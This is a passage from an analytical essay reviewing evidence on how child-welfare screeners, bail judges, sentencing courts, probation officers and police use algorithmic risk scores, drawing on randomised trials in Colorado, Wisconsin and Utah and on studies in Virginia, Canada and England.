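The Kentucky report describes three common criticisms of that state's process. First, critics say that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, so a worker who follows the form correctly may close a report that the law would allow the department to investigate. Second, they say that the department fails to link repeated reports about the same child. Several reports can each be too minor to act on but together describe a serious problem. Third, they say that the screening for neglect does not distinguish it from poverty, which would lead to unnecessary investigations of poor families. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, three quarters of reports include an allegation of neglect, so this distinction affects much of the work.

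The first two criticisms imply that Kentucky investigates too little, and the third that it investigates the wrong families, so changing the number of investigations could not answer all three. A predictive risk model includes more history in each decision, which would help with the unlinked reports but could make the confusion with poverty worse. In the Douglas County model, for example, nearly half of the predictors concern public benefits.

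### The reports that Kentucky closes

Since 2018, Kentucky has typically received more than 100,000 reports a year and opened roughly 45,000 investigations, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission (2024). *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026), an unsigned local news article from Focal News, gives the commission's figures for 2025. That year the state investigated 58,778 reports, found that 33,827 did not meet its criteria, and flagged another 27,695 as needing resources, which presumably means help for the family.

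On these figures, 28% of Kentucky's reports fell short of the criteria and another 23% were in the group that needed resources, although the state is often said to screen out about half. This makes it hard to compare states by screening rates. Colorado teams can also send a family visitor or offer voluntary services after screening a report out.

Ladd (2026) found in an investigation for the Kentucky Lantern that dozens of children die or nearly die every year after the state has screened out an earlier report about them. A state panel that reviews such cases counted 79 in 2024 and 63 in 2025, according to Focal News. One such child, a five-month-old girl, died in May 2022 while sharing a bed with two adults and a sibling. Months earlier, the state had closed a report about the mental stability of one of the adults, her great-aunt's husband. The great-aunt later tested positive for methamphetamine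 and cocaine.

These deaths are serious enough to justify examining every case, but they are weak evidence of how well workers screen reports. There were 63 cases in 2025 and about 61,000 reports that the state did not investigate that year, or roughly one case for every thousand such reports. The comparison is inexact because the earlier reports about these children may go back several years. To catch most of these children by investigating more reports, the state would probably have to investigate a great many more. It would also help to know how many children died after an investigation. In the girl's case, a caseworker visited the home a month before her death and judged the sleeping arrangements appropriate.

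Grimon and Mills calculated from California records for 2014 to 2019 that most children whom the state confirmed as victims for the first time had been named in an earlier report that nobody investigated. They take this as a sign that agencies often investigate the wrong families. This is better evidence than the Kentucky deaths, because confirmed maltreatment is much more common than death. But the figure covers only children who were later confirmed as victims, so it does not show what share of decisions not to investigate were mistakes, which is what a worker with a new report needs to know.

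Workload also affects how serious a report must be before workers investigate it. Kentucky's review panel warned in 2016 that screening out "may also serve to control workload". Under state law, social service workers should have no more than 25 cases each, but the average in June 2026 was 30. If the number of available investigators determines how many reports are investigated, a report that would lead to a visit in a quiet month may not in a busy one. A risk score could at best help an agency choose better which families to visit with the investigators it has, and two trials in Colorado tested whether it does.

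### What teams in Douglas County did with the score

Douglas County randomly assigned its teams to meet with or without access to the risk score, and agreed to film the meetings for Eiermann and colleagues. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. The teams with access were to finish their first discussion and reach an assessment before opening the score, then take the score into account in the final decision.

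The workers had three hours of training, but most knew little about how the model worked. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. Others did not know which records the score came from, or assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. Reports that arrived after 5 p.m. sometimes had no score, because the program ran once a day, at the close of business.

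When the score matched the team's view, the workers said so and went on to the next report. One called the combination of a closed report and a low score "nice". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a worker questioned a score that matched the team's view.

Workers disliked scores in the middle of the range and ignored them. One team, undecided about a complicated report, opened the score and found an 8, which did not help the members decide. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Workers could only investigate a report or close it, and they did not see which a middling score favoured.

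But the workers took the score of 8 for a medium risk when it was a low one. At that time, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of going into care within two years, compared with 35% for children who scored 20. The screen displayed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the score. The county could also have helped by agreeing on a percentage above which a score should count in favour of an investigation. Eiermann and colleagues saw no team reason from such a threshold.

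Teams discussed the score longest when it contradicted their own view. Workers then looked for faults in the tool and rarely reconsidered their judgement. One of their three main arguments was that the model relied too much on the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the parents' substance use was an old problem that the agency had already investigated. In another case, a worker expected a low score because the family's only earlier trouble was a drink-driving charge, while the present worry was a divorce that seemed to have set off a parent's drinking.

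Others suspected that the model gave too much weight to some facts, especially alcohol, alleged sexual abuse and the child's young age, but they had no way to check. They also pointed to information that the model could not take into account, such as who had made the report, whether the family was already getting help, or which parent the child was staying with. For example, one team thought a score was too high because it reflected earlier allegations against a biological parent, with whom the child did not stay overnight, rather than the new stepparent the child was temporarily living with.

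Much of this criticism was correct, since the model did not include the new allegation. But the workers applied it selectively, even though a score that misses recent events does so whether or not it agrees with the team. A team that trusts the score only when it agrees with them becomes more confident without gaining new information.

Eiermann and colleagues expected this habit to weaken any link between scores and decisions, and tested for one with a logistic regression. Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98. The p-value was 0.72, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear 72% of the time if none existed. However, the estimate is imprecise. The coefficient was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, so the odds of an investigation for a child scoring 20 could have been anywhere from about a sixth to three times those for a child scoring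 1.

The regression is also a poor test of whether the score influenced anyone. A team that had never seen the score might still investigate families with long histories more often, which would produce a link between scores and investigations. The absence of a link doesn't show that workers ignored the score either, because there may be none without the tool. Grimon and Mills found an almost flat relationship between scores and investigations in their county, nearly the same whether or not the team could see the score.

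The transcripts are better evidence. In them, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In the case with the lacerations, the team had decided to close the report, but after seeing a score of 16, one worker pressed the others to take the uncertainty about the injury more seriously. In the second case, which concerned alleged sexual abuse, the team had closed the report because the child already had another one open. A worker felt uncomfortable with this after seeing a score of 20, and the team messaged the colleagues who had the open report to propose combining the two.

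Both changes were towards investigation, which fits a worry about being blamed for a missed case. Another team feared that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score". But two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The workers also knew that researchers were filming them, and the recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. A team that had used the score for years might treat it differently. The teams in the recordings showed no sign of resisting the tool on principle or seeing it as a threat to their authority.

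### The trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The first time somebody reported a household, the computer randomly assigned it to a group whose scores the team could see or to a group whose scores stayed hidden. The household kept that assignment for any later reports. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the scores but did not require it. Teams recorded the scores in their meeting notes for 73% of the decisions in which scores were available, and some teams may have looked at scores without recording them.

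To measure harm, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit anywhere in the state: high-priority admissions, injuries, emergency visits that better care could have avoided, visits related to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and visits where the hospital recorded maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old injury. They put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index.

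The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the team could see, with a p-value of 0.046. A standard deviation measures how much children typically differ from one another. Children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations above the others, so the tool's effect was about a ninth of that gap. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, with a p-value of 0.068, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The other five kinds of visit also fell, by 12% to 44%, but none of those results met the threshold either.

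Before a trial, researchers can register the outcomes they intend to test, so that they can't choose the most favourable ones afterwards. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of hospital visit but not a way of combining them, and the combined index is their main result. They tried four other combinations and got similar results. The weakest came from a count of separate visits, with a p-value of 0.100.

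They also found that the tool reduced the share of children with the worst hospital records, the top 1% on the index, from about 15 to 6 per 1,000. This would be the most valuable effect, since more than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment were in that group. It also has the smallest p-value, about 0.004. But they had not registered this analysis or the one limited to children from the trial's first year, which found a slightly larger effect on the index (0.06 standard deviations). Both results need confirmation in another trial.

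Further checks support the main finding. For 11% of the children in the group with visible scores, workers tried to open the score but it was temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than those with hidden scores, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so the result does not seem to come from families avoiding doctors.

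The size of the effect is harder to accept. The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw the scores, so any benefit had to come from visiting different children. If the tool redirected 100 of the 300 visits among every 1,000 children, each redirected visit would have to prevent, on average, a third of an admission more than the visit it replaced in order to prevent 34 injury admissions. The average child with a hidden score had only a sixth of an admission. The redirected visits would therefore have to reach children with at least twice the average number of injuries, and prevent all of them. This is possible, because a small number of children had most of the harm. The median child in the worst 1% had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. But the calculation suggests that the true effect is probably smaller than 21%.

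The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. One reason Grimon and Mills suggest is that the allegation often determines the decision. Another is that 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. Investigations did rise among children whose hospital records showed harm, and they fell among healthier children.

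Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes from the meetings, using software that measures how similar texts are in meaning. When teams could see the scores, their notes seem to have covered more about matters that the score left out, such as the make-up of the family and how its circumstances had changed. The benefit was largest for complicated reports, including those in which the team had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them consider what the new allegation meant in light of that history. The discussions did not get significantly shorter, so if the score saved time, the teams used that time for something else. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from notes that workers wrote for another purpose.

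The agency's own records show much less. New reports about the same children fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals from home. Grimon and Mills consider new reports a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to see the child. A sceptic could argue that if children were safer, some sign of it should also have appeared in these records.

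The results on race come from a small number of children, since only 170 of the 4,681 (3.6%) were Black. When teams could not see the scores, Black children in the lower half of predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children in that half. When teams could see the scores, this gap nearly disappeared, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 Black children, so one child could change a group's rate by four percentage points. Teams also make one decision for a whole household, and the average report lists more than two children, so 23 children may come from only about ten families.

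Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80%, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. They reported a highly significant result in an earlier version of the study, then corrected it after finding an error in how a statistics program handled their variables.

### Why the two Colorado trials differ

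Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also worked on the transcript study, published the results of the Douglas County trial in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, who discuss a 2022 version of the paper, mention that discussion time fell slightly and investigation rates changed somewhat. They say that disruption by the pandemic left the trial too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

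| | Douglas County | Grimon and Mills's county |
|---|---|---|
| When the team opened the score | After a first discussion and assessment | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating |
| What chance decided | Which team on which day saw scores | Which households had visible scores, for the whole trial |
| Investigations | Slightly more of the high-risk reports | No change overall or at high scores |
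| Length of discussion | Slightly shorter | No significant change |
| Later harm to children | Too little data to tell | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |

The most interesting difference is when the teams learned the score. In Douglas County, the team read the family's history, discussed the report and formed a view before anyone opened the score, so the score could only confirm or challenge that view. In the other county, a worker, usually the supervisor, read out the score before the team deliberated, when it could still affect which questions the team asked. People defend an opinion more readily once they have stated it in front of colleagues, which would explain why the Douglas County teams concentrated on finding fault with the tool.

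Some evidence goes against this explanation. If an early score helps by saving teams the work of going through the history, discussions should have become shorter where teams saw it early. Instead, they became slightly shorter in Douglas County, where the score came too late to save that work. The early score may have improved the discussions without shortening them, but neither trial was designed to show this.

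The method of randomisation may explain some of the difference in what the trials found about children's later lives. Douglas County assigned teams by the day, so a family whose first report was discussed without a score could have its next one discussed with a score. Most reports concern families with earlier reports, so over time many families in the comparison group would have been exposed to the tool at some point. This exposure makes the two groups more alike and hides any lasting effect. But it cannot explain the transcripts, because they record what a team did with a particular score on the day.

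The two trials also measured different things, and this may matter most. Grimon and Mills found their clearest effects in hospital records. The agency's data showed no detectable change in new reports, removals or the overall number of investigations. With only that data, they would probably have reported that the tool made little difference. The Douglas County tool may therefore have helped children in a way that the trial could not detect, or it may have done nothing for them.

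Training could also have played a part. Workers in Grimon and Mills's county knew what went into the score and what it predicted, and had practised on examples in which they should not follow it, while many workers in Douglas County did not understand the score. But workers in both counties left the percentage out of their discussions, so better training did not correct every misreading.

All these explanations are untested. Neither trial varied when teams opened the score, the training or the unit of randomisation, and the counties differed in all three, as well as in their models and families. An agency could test the timing fairly cheaply by having its teams open the score before the discussion for some households and after it for others, then comparing the children's later hospital records.

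## Judging whether someone will reoffend

Courts, probation officers and police forces also use risk scores, mainly to judge whether someone will commit another crime. They make this judgement at different moments and can act on it in different ways, so the same score may matter a good deal in one office and hardly at all in another.

### Bail, probation and police work

PBS Wisconsin, a public broadcaster, reported on a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The criminal complaint in one case accused him of throwing his fiancée to the floor, punching her and taking the phone from her hand when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond. The public defender asked for a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court that costs nothing. Asmus, who was presiding, called it "a close call",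 ordered the signature bond and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The assessment (PSA) is a risk score that judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive before deciding on release.

A person at a bail hearing has not yet been found guilty. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a consensus that people should stay out of jail at this stage unless the risks of release are high enough. Judges ordinarily consider the risk that the person will miss a later court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. Arizona and Iowa tell judges to weigh both along with other factors, whereas New York's law, as the study describes it, concerns only missed court dates. Judges can therefore be allowed to base a bail decision on a forecast of new crime in one state but not in another, however accurate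 the forecast is.

At sentencing, the court has already decided guilt, and it weighs the risk of reoffending against the seriousness of the crime and how much blame the person deserves. The online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) study of Virginia's courts lists states that use risk assessment in sentencing, including Alabama, Hawaii, Illinois, Oregon and, for sex offenders, Colorado.

A probation officer usually meets the person after sentencing and supervises them in the community. The officer has to estimate how likely a new offence is, what might lead to one, and what could be done about it in the coming months. A police officer choosing whom to watch may have no hearing or appointment to prompt the decision, and starts from a list of people with police records. This is closer to the Gladsaxe project than to a child abuse hotline.

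All of them rely on proxy outcomes. In the trials of the PSA described below, researchers counted a new crime when police arrested or cited someone for an offence that could carry jail time, and a missed court date when the court issued a warrant. Neither event can happen while the person is in jail. The count of new crimes leaves out offences that nobody reports and includes arrests that end in acquittal. People whom the police watch closely are also more likely to be caught.

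### Scoring a person by checklist

Many probation services use a checklist from the Level of Service family, which Canadian psychologists developed. Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009), in *Negotiated Risk*, count more than ten versions, for men, women and young people, and for decisions about sentencing, prison placement and release. One version, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), covers the probation officer's job from the first reading of the file to the supervision plan.

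The officer reads the person's file, which contains the criminal record and often reports by the police and earlier officers, then interviews the person about work, family, friends, spare time, drink and drugs. The officer uses both sources to score 43 items in eight areas, and each item adds one point or none. Eight of the items concern criminal history and are fixed, since nothing the person does now can remove an old conviction. Most of the others can change, such as whether the person has a job or spends time with people who commit crimes. The total places the person in one of five levels, from very low to very high. The officer can override the level and give a reason. Finally, the officer draws up a plan that sets goals for the changeable factors and how closely to supervise the person.

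A score built only from the criminal record would hardly ever fall, however much someone's life improved, and would give the officer nothing to work on. The changeable factors solve that problem, but scoring them takes more judgement than counting convictions. Officers may disagree, for example, about whether someone "could make better use of time", which is one of the LS/CMI's items. For some items, the officer rates the person's situation from 0 to 3, and a 0 or 1 adds a point to the total. A total of 19 means medium risk and 20 means high risk, so an officer who rates a strained marriage as 1 instead of 2 can move someone up a level. The total doesn't show how many of its points came from such judgements.

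Another item concerns the person's attitude towards supervision. As with "cooperation with agency" on the Washington child welfare form, the problem is that a person may get a higher score for resenting the officer.

Hannah-Moffat and colleagues interviewed 71 criminal justice professionals in Canada about risk tools, which some scholars had argued were taking away practitioners' skills and discretion. The interviews suggested that practitioners both resisted and welcomed the tools. They liked having a score because it made their decisions easier to defend in public, but they still regarded experience and clinical knowledge as central. They also used their discretion to soften what they saw as discriminatory effects of the assessment.

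*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) summarises the Canadian study and Gwen Robinson's 2003 study of English probation. In both, staff used their control over the inputs to get scores that matched their own judgement, and in some cases to prevent what they saw as racial bias.

This can be read as a sensible correction. If an officer knows that a man's friends have convictions mainly because police patrol his neighbourhood heavily, counting the friends against him would repeat the bias of the patrols. But adjusting the answers also removes the independent information the tool was meant to supply. The teams in Douglas County who disagreed with a score left it unchanged. When a probation officer adjusts the answers, the record does not show the disagreement, and a judge who later reads the total may take it as separate confirmation of the officer's opinion. The interviews show that staff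 adjust scores and why, but not how often, by how much, or whether the adjusted scores predict better. An agency could learn more by having two officers score the same person independently.

The adjustments can also work against the client. Hannah-Moffat and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Hudson and Bramhall which found that offenders' ethnicity can influence the risk factors that probation officers attribute to them. Discretion can therefore introduce bias into a score as well as remove it. *Risk analysis and the new practitioner* (2007) raises the possibility that overstretched staff with too little training inflate risk levels and send people to unsuitable cognitive therapy programmes, so that some needlessly end up in custody. Its pilot study was too small to settle this.

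The same article raises the question of whether these systems work only in the hands of people with the casework skills they were supposed to replace. The question seems fair. The prison and probation services of England and Wales introduced a similar instrument, OASys, with a 300-page manual. A manual can define a drink problem, but an officer who can report someone to the court still has to get that person to talk honestly about their drinking.

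### The same score in Wisconsin and Utah

The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, with fixed weights based on past cases. It involves no interview or changeable factors, and it does not use race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent crime. Local rules, called the Decision Making Framework, then turn the scores into a recommendation on release. Staff in the court clerk's office in Dane County compiled all this from online records. They had little room to adjust an answer, so the discretion lay with the officials who wrote the local rules and with the person presiding at the hearing.

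Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, Dane County tested the score in a randomised trial. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival and printed the assessment only for those with an even last digit. Imai and colleagues published preliminary results for 1,891 people. The presiding officials ordered a signature bond for 705 of the 948 people whose score they could see and 705 of the 943 whose score they could not, so the rates were almost identical. There was weak evidence that the score led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for high-risk men. Among women, 84% got a signature bond with the score and 79% without it, but each group had only about 200 women, so chance could easily produce that gap.

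Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. In the full data, decisions did move towards the recommendations, though modestly. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Most of those who lost the signature bond had to pay low bail, $500 or less. Yet 28% of people whose scores were shown to officials were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose scores were hidden. The trial also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

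They offer two explanations as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky from safe people well in this county, since rates of missed court dates rose only a little from the lowest scores to the highest. The other is that bail itself prevents little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after bail, and that the official's choice makes no difference to the outcome for the rest. Even the 13-point shift at score 5 would then have prevented misconduct by fewer than one in every hundred people with that score, if 5% of those affected were people whom bail deters.

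Dane County decided to end the randomisation long before these results came out. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that staff would print the assessment for every eligible person in custody from 3 January 2020.

#### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

A trial can show that decisions changed, but showing whether they improved is harder, because when a judge sets bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that partly solves it for trials like Dane County's.

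They count two kinds of mistake: a free release of someone who then offends, and bail for someone who would not have offended after a free release. Let N be the share of all people who get a free release and offend, and B the share who get bail. Let X be the unknown share who would offend if everyone got a free release. Then X − N is the share who get bail and would have offended after a free release, so B − (X − N) is the share who get bail needlessly. The total share of mistakes is N + B − (X − N), or 2N + B − X.

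X is still unknown, but because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, X should be the same in both groups, and it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. In the preliminary Dane County counts, N was 22.4% without the score and 21.3% with it, and B was 25.2% and 25.6%. The error rate was therefore 1.7 percentage points lower with the score, but the standard error was nearly 4 points, so this is not a detectable improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their fuller analysis.

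They also calculated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendations automatically. The error rate for missed court dates and violent crime would have been significantly higher than the officials', largely because of needless bail. A large language model also did worse than the officials, but the test dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models could do.

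The sum above treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept for violent crime. The method also works with unequal weights, because X still cancels. But whatever the weights, it counts bail as a mistake whenever the person would have behaved well, even if the official had other legal reasons for ordering it.

#### Judges who disagree with the score

The newest results come from a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests in which it was randomly decided whether the judge saw the assessment. Utah judges make the first decision without hearing from the defence or the prosecution. They work from a paper file with the charges and a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and can also search for the person's criminal history.

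The published counts from both trials show how differently the officials treated similar recommendations:

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommendation is release without cash | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Official orders release without cash | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision differs from the recommendation | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

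In both places, the recommendation was release without cash for about two thirds of people. Dane County's officials were more lenient than the recommendations, and Utah's judges were far harsher. Among people recommended for release, the Utah judges demanded cash from about 80% when they could not see the recommendation and 72% when they could. Seeing the score moved decisions about six percentage points closer to the recommendations in each place, but most of the disagreement remained. Utah's judges may be harsher partly because they decide without a hearing and read only the police account, but the two places also differ in their laws and in the people whom police arrest.

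More lenient decisions do not seem to have led to much more crime in Utah. When the published rates are weighted by group size, about 16% of people were rearrested within two years where the score was hidden from judges, and 17% where judges saw it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Disagreement on this scale also occurs outside the PSA. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In that case, the courts held that the county's bail system was unconstitutional, partly because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice. A high rate of departure can therefore reflect either careful attention to individuals or arbitrary decisions, and the rate alone does not show which.

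The results of a trial of a risk score also depend on which officials take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) replaced the real officials in the Dane County data with simulated ones who responded more or less strongly to the score, to see how the estimated effect would change. An average effect from one courthouse may not hold in another where officials pay more attention to the score, or none.

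#### Whom would bail help?

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to criticise risk scores in general. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone, but the judge also needs to know what difference bail would make. The researchers sort people into four groups. Some would offend whether or not the judge demands cash bail, and some would not offend in either case. Others would offend only without cash bail, and the rest would offend only with it.

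Bail can be more useful for a defendant with a lower risk of rearrest, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a new crime counts as 1 unit of harm and cash bail as 0.1, including the expense and the harm to the defendant. Defendant A has a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail and a 25% chance on bail. Defendant B has a 20% chance without bail and a 5% chance on bail. For A, the expected harm is 0.30 without bail and 0.35 with it, so the judge should release A without bail. For B, it is 0.20 without bail and 0.15 with it, so the judge should set bail. A risk score would rank A as more dangerous, and a judge who therefore set bail for A and not for B would get both decisions wrong.

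In practice, nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, and Imai and colleagues don't build a tool to estimate it, as they acknowledge. They show instead how one's judgement of the existing score depends on one's values. The more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the wider the range of other assumptions under which Utah's judges did better with the score, mainly because it made them more lenient. Someone who considers a few hundred dollars' bail a trivial burden could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

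### Scores and recommendations at sentencing in Virginia

A printout like the PSA's contains both a forecast and a recommended action, and a judge may respond to either. Albright separated the two using bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. During that period, the recommendations changed while the predictions stayed the same, and the judges' decisions changed too.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to use risk scores in sentencing two kinds of offender. For nonviolent offenders, a low score brought a recommendation to divert the person from jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. Judges could ignore these recommendations. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just below a cutoff with people just above it. The two groups are almost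 equally risky, so any jump in sentences at the cutoff comes from the recommendation rather than the risk.

Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the guidelines recommended for diversion. The child protection teams in Douglas County had no cutoff of this kind.

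Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect of the scores by comparing how outcomes changed for offenders who became eligible for scoring and for those who did not. Among nonviolent offenders, total imprisonment stayed the same, while sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. If the scores had helped judges identify dangerous people, this shift should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

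They attribute much of this to age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score considerably. But judges have traditionally seen youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old seems less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%.

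A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old with a high risk score may have judged the risk correctly. This weakens a common argument for algorithms. A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm for pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, but part of that gain would have to come from detaining young people whom judges had decided to release for reasons other than risk. Leniency towards the young is less justified at bail than at sentencing, because bail is supposed to be preventive rather than a punishment, but Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to show it anyway.

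The researchers in Virginia also tested whether prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend afterwards, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. Instead, imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The judges' decisions therefore affected crime, whereas bail in Dane County seemed to change little. But the Virginia judges did not use prison mainly for the people with the highest risk scores.

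The other explanation is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. A score that explains little about individuals can still sort groups fairly well, as the Colorado score did. It is less clear whether the Virginia scores added anything to what judges already knew from the criminal record.

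Statewide, the scores did not detectably change the gap between Black and white defendants, but the gap widened in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores.

Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, which surprised Stevenson and Doleac because the state had designed the scheme only to allow longer ones. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has far worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gives a judge who wants to be lenient a way to defend the decision. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political advertisements in the 1980s. It is a guess, but it matches what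 the Canadian probation staff said about defending their decisions.

The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), still finds that judges systematically departed from the recommendations and that there were no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in imprisonment. Its simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison overall, but young people would have received longer sentences.

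### Police officers and the ranked list

Marciniak interviewed seven members of a mid-sized English police force in 2018. Since 2016, the force had scored everyone in its database who was a suspect or had a conviction, and it updated the scores regularly. The force had been losing money for years and wanted to prioritise dangerous people instead of particular types of crime.

The score is the risk of reoffending multiplied by a harm score. The risk comes from a decision tree that the developers built from two years of data on prolific offenders. The tree uses the number and type of recent offences, the time since the last one and the average time between them. The harm score is the sum of the values given to every offence in the person's career, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary, so three burglaries count for more harm than one murder. Offences never drop out of the harm score,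 so a person's overall score can fall only if their risk of reoffending does.

The officers can see both parts of the score, another number that shows how much of the harm is recent, and the case files behind it. This makes the score much easier to question than the one Timothy Byrne saw in Pittsburgh. A chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on the force's most wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry. They never charged her. The developers meant the score to count only convictions and cases still before the courts, so her arrest should not have raised it. Officers looked at the file and took her off the list. Another interviewee pointed out that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness in the database. A mistake that would have gone unnoticed in a paper file can now change whom the police pursue.

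Probation staff can adjust a score through their answers, but these officers could only correct errors in the records. They used their discretion afterwards, filtering the list by area, age, type of offence or date of release from custody and then looking into the names at the top. They usually knew these people already, but occasionally the score drew their attention to someone they had missed. In one case, officers had visited a home where a neighbour had reported a threat between two brothers, and had seen no great danger. A colleague then noticed a high score and found from the file that the young man who had made the threat might well fetch a knife and use it. The force put stronger safeguards in place.

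The list also missed people. The detective chief inspector recalled a woman who received threats and dead animals and was later stabbed. Events moved quickly, and there was no earlier offending to base a score on. People who had offended elsewhere could also score too low because the force lacked their records. The neighbourhood sergeant cared about drug use and persistent minor offending in the town centre, which mattered to residents but counted for little in a system that gave most weight to serious harm. For these problems, officers relied on what they and their colleagues knew.

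They still had to take the score into account. In meetings about priorities, anyone who wanted to leave a high-scoring person alone had to explain why. The chief inspector imagined a serious incident after which somebody would say of the warning, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" It was safest to look at the score and record a reason for doing nothing, because the decision could then be defended whether or not it was right. A team in Douglas County had a similar worry about its supervisor.

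Marciniak's interviewees were early adopters suggested by the force's manager for the software, so they were probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues. Even they knew only in general terms how the force calculated the score, although the explanation was on the same platform. Other officers may well ignore the score. Marciniak mentions research by Brayne and Christin, among others, in which patrol officers resisted software that predicts where crime will happen because they doubted it. Interviews also cannot show whether the force prevented any crime, and nobody in the study compared what happened to people near the top of the list with what happened to similar people whom officers did not pursue.

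Officers could not tell from the score what to do about the people it ranked highest. The chief inspector could manage perhaps the top one or two, and by the next meeting there would be new names. Working with one person took three to six months, so each new name meant dropping someone or adding to the load. The force had no policy for making this choice, and the chief inspector decided by "gut instinct". Sometimes timing mattered more than risk. When a rough sleeper tried to fill in a housing form in a doorway, the neighbourhood sergeant took it as a sign that the person might now accept help.

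Officers could ask social services or housing providers for support, but those services had also lost funding. Arrests and court orders were easier to get. Detectives prioritised a high-scoring person wanted for shoplifting because of who the person was, not because of the theft. The sergeant's team had recently obtained an order banning one man from the main places where he had offended. Breaking such an order can lead to prison, and the sergeant thought the officer responsible wanted to see the man locked up.

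## Ranking homeless people for scarce housing

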